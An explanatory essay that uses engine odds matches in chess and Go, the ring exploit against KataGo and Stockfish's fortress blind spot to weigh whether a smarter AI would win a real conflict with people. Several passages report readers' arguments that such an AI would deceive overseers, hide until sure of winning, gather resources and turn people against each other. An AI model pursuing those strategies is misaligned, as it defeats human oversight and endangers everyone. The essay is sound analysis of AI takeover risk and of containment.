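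An engine can lose its lead without getting weaker if an opponent finds a flaw in its play. KataGo's developers can restore the lead by training on the attack, until someone finds a new version. Morse tells Lantz that the obvious forms of the ring attack no longer work. He believes many other flaws exist and people could understand them, though less easily than the ring attack. Chess engines have known blind spots too. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a line that Stockfish recommended as good for one side. The line ended in a fortress, a position the other side can hold despite having less material. Stockfish evaluated the position as a draw only when someone stepped through the moves. Leela does no better in such positions. A fortress can save a draw but won't usually win a game, so this flaw is less useful to an opponent than KataGo's.

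The Leela odds bots learned to exploit common human mistakes, much as the adversarial policy learned to exploit KataGo. People can adapt during a series of games, but a machine could too, for example by studying one person's past games.

### How real conflicts differ from games

The premise that real conflicts resemble games is the hardest to defend. Chess and Go leave out many features of real conflicts, and most of these seem to help the smarter side.

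The rules of chess are fixed, but in a real conflict a clever opponent might find a kind of move that nobody had thought of. One LessWrong reader argued that human institutions are badly designed and easy to topple, citing Operation Bernhard, Germany's wartime plan to forge British banknotes. Another reader replied that Britain could have used tax and bank records to restore people's savings and then issued more secure notes. Without fixed rules, the smarter side has more room to find loopholes, but the side that controls the institutions can close them. It can do so only after noticing the problem, which gives the smarter side an advantage.

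Chess and Go players can also see the whole board, and titotal concedes that secrets, deception and betrayal would favour the smarter side. A reader of titotal's Substack version objected that the example of an AI caught early assumes people have already won the most important contest, because detecting deception also depends on intelligence. The reader doubted that a superintelligent AI would let anyone notice a conflict until it had made sure of winning.

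Hidden information also limits the smarter side. An AI can't work out where every military bunker is if the clues don't exist. Some events are too chaotic to predict far ahead, so a much more intelligent forecaster may do no better than an ordinary one at predicting the weather on a given day next year. In titotal's discussion, one reader argued that because of such uncertainty, intelligence helps only on average over a long time, and that resources might matter more in a single contest. This is one of the better optimistic arguments. The counterargument is that a conflict consists of many smaller decisions, and an AI could gain a little from each.

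Turn-taking helps people because Leela has to wait for its opponent to move, even though it can think faster. In a conflict without turns, a fast AI might make a thousand decisions while a person makes one. Building and transporting things would still take time for both sides, so the AI's speed advantage would be greatest in activities that happen on computers.

Readers on both forums also argued that ability becomes more valuable as the number of options grows. Nobody, however intelligent, can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, because it has too few possible moves for extra ability to help. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Clancy suggested Go as a test because it has far more possible strategies than chess. If Go engines had discovered more ideas that people had missed or couldn't understand, that would suggest that superintelligence becomes more powerful in more open settings.

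The match results don't clearly show such a pattern. The best Go player needed a starting lead worth about 5 percent of the board, and a strong grandmaster needs about 8 percent more material in classical chess. These percentages aren't directly comparable, and two games are too few to establish a trend. Play within a single game supports the idea better. People beat Leela by exchanging pieces until it has few possible moves left, and the near-beginner who won could then check each move for danger. Restricting a capable AI system's options follows the same principle, although those options are much harder to list when people also want the system to be useful.

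In chess, a losing player can still try to draw. A stalemate might also be enough for people in a real conflict if they only want to keep what they have. A stalemate would help the side with more resources, unless the AI used the time to become stronger. Chess players can also try again after a defeat. At rook odds, titotal lost about 20 games before managing a draw, and Shin changed his whole approach after losing his first game. A serious conflict might not allow a second attempt, which could also hurt the AI, because an AI that tried and failed would have revealed itself.

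Chess players can't recruit their opponent's pieces, and they can gain new ones only by promoting a pawn. Outside chess, a smarter side that started with few resources could earn money, make allies or improve itself. One LessWrong reader noted that "humanity" is a large number of people who can be deceived or turned against each other, rather than a single player. But people can have allies too, and titotal suggested that a less intelligent AI under human control might help defeat a more intelligent one. In 2014, however, Naroditsky and Nakamura did badly against Stockfish despite help from an older engine, which suggests that an ally would need to be nearly as capable as the opponent, or that people would also need a large advantage in resources.

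Players in a match agree to play, and the organisers set the handicap in advance, but an AI that expected to lose wouldn't have to start a conflict. Several LessWrong readers thought it would cooperate, hide or gather resources until it was likely to win, and that a war against all of humanity from a weak position would be a strategic mistake even for a person. In their view, titotal's scenario assumes an AI that is brilliant at fighting but poor at deciding when to fight. The scenario is still possible, because an AI could misjudge its chances or people could discover its plans by luck. People can also avoid a conflict by not building a system or by limiting what it can reach, but only if they act before the handicap is gone.
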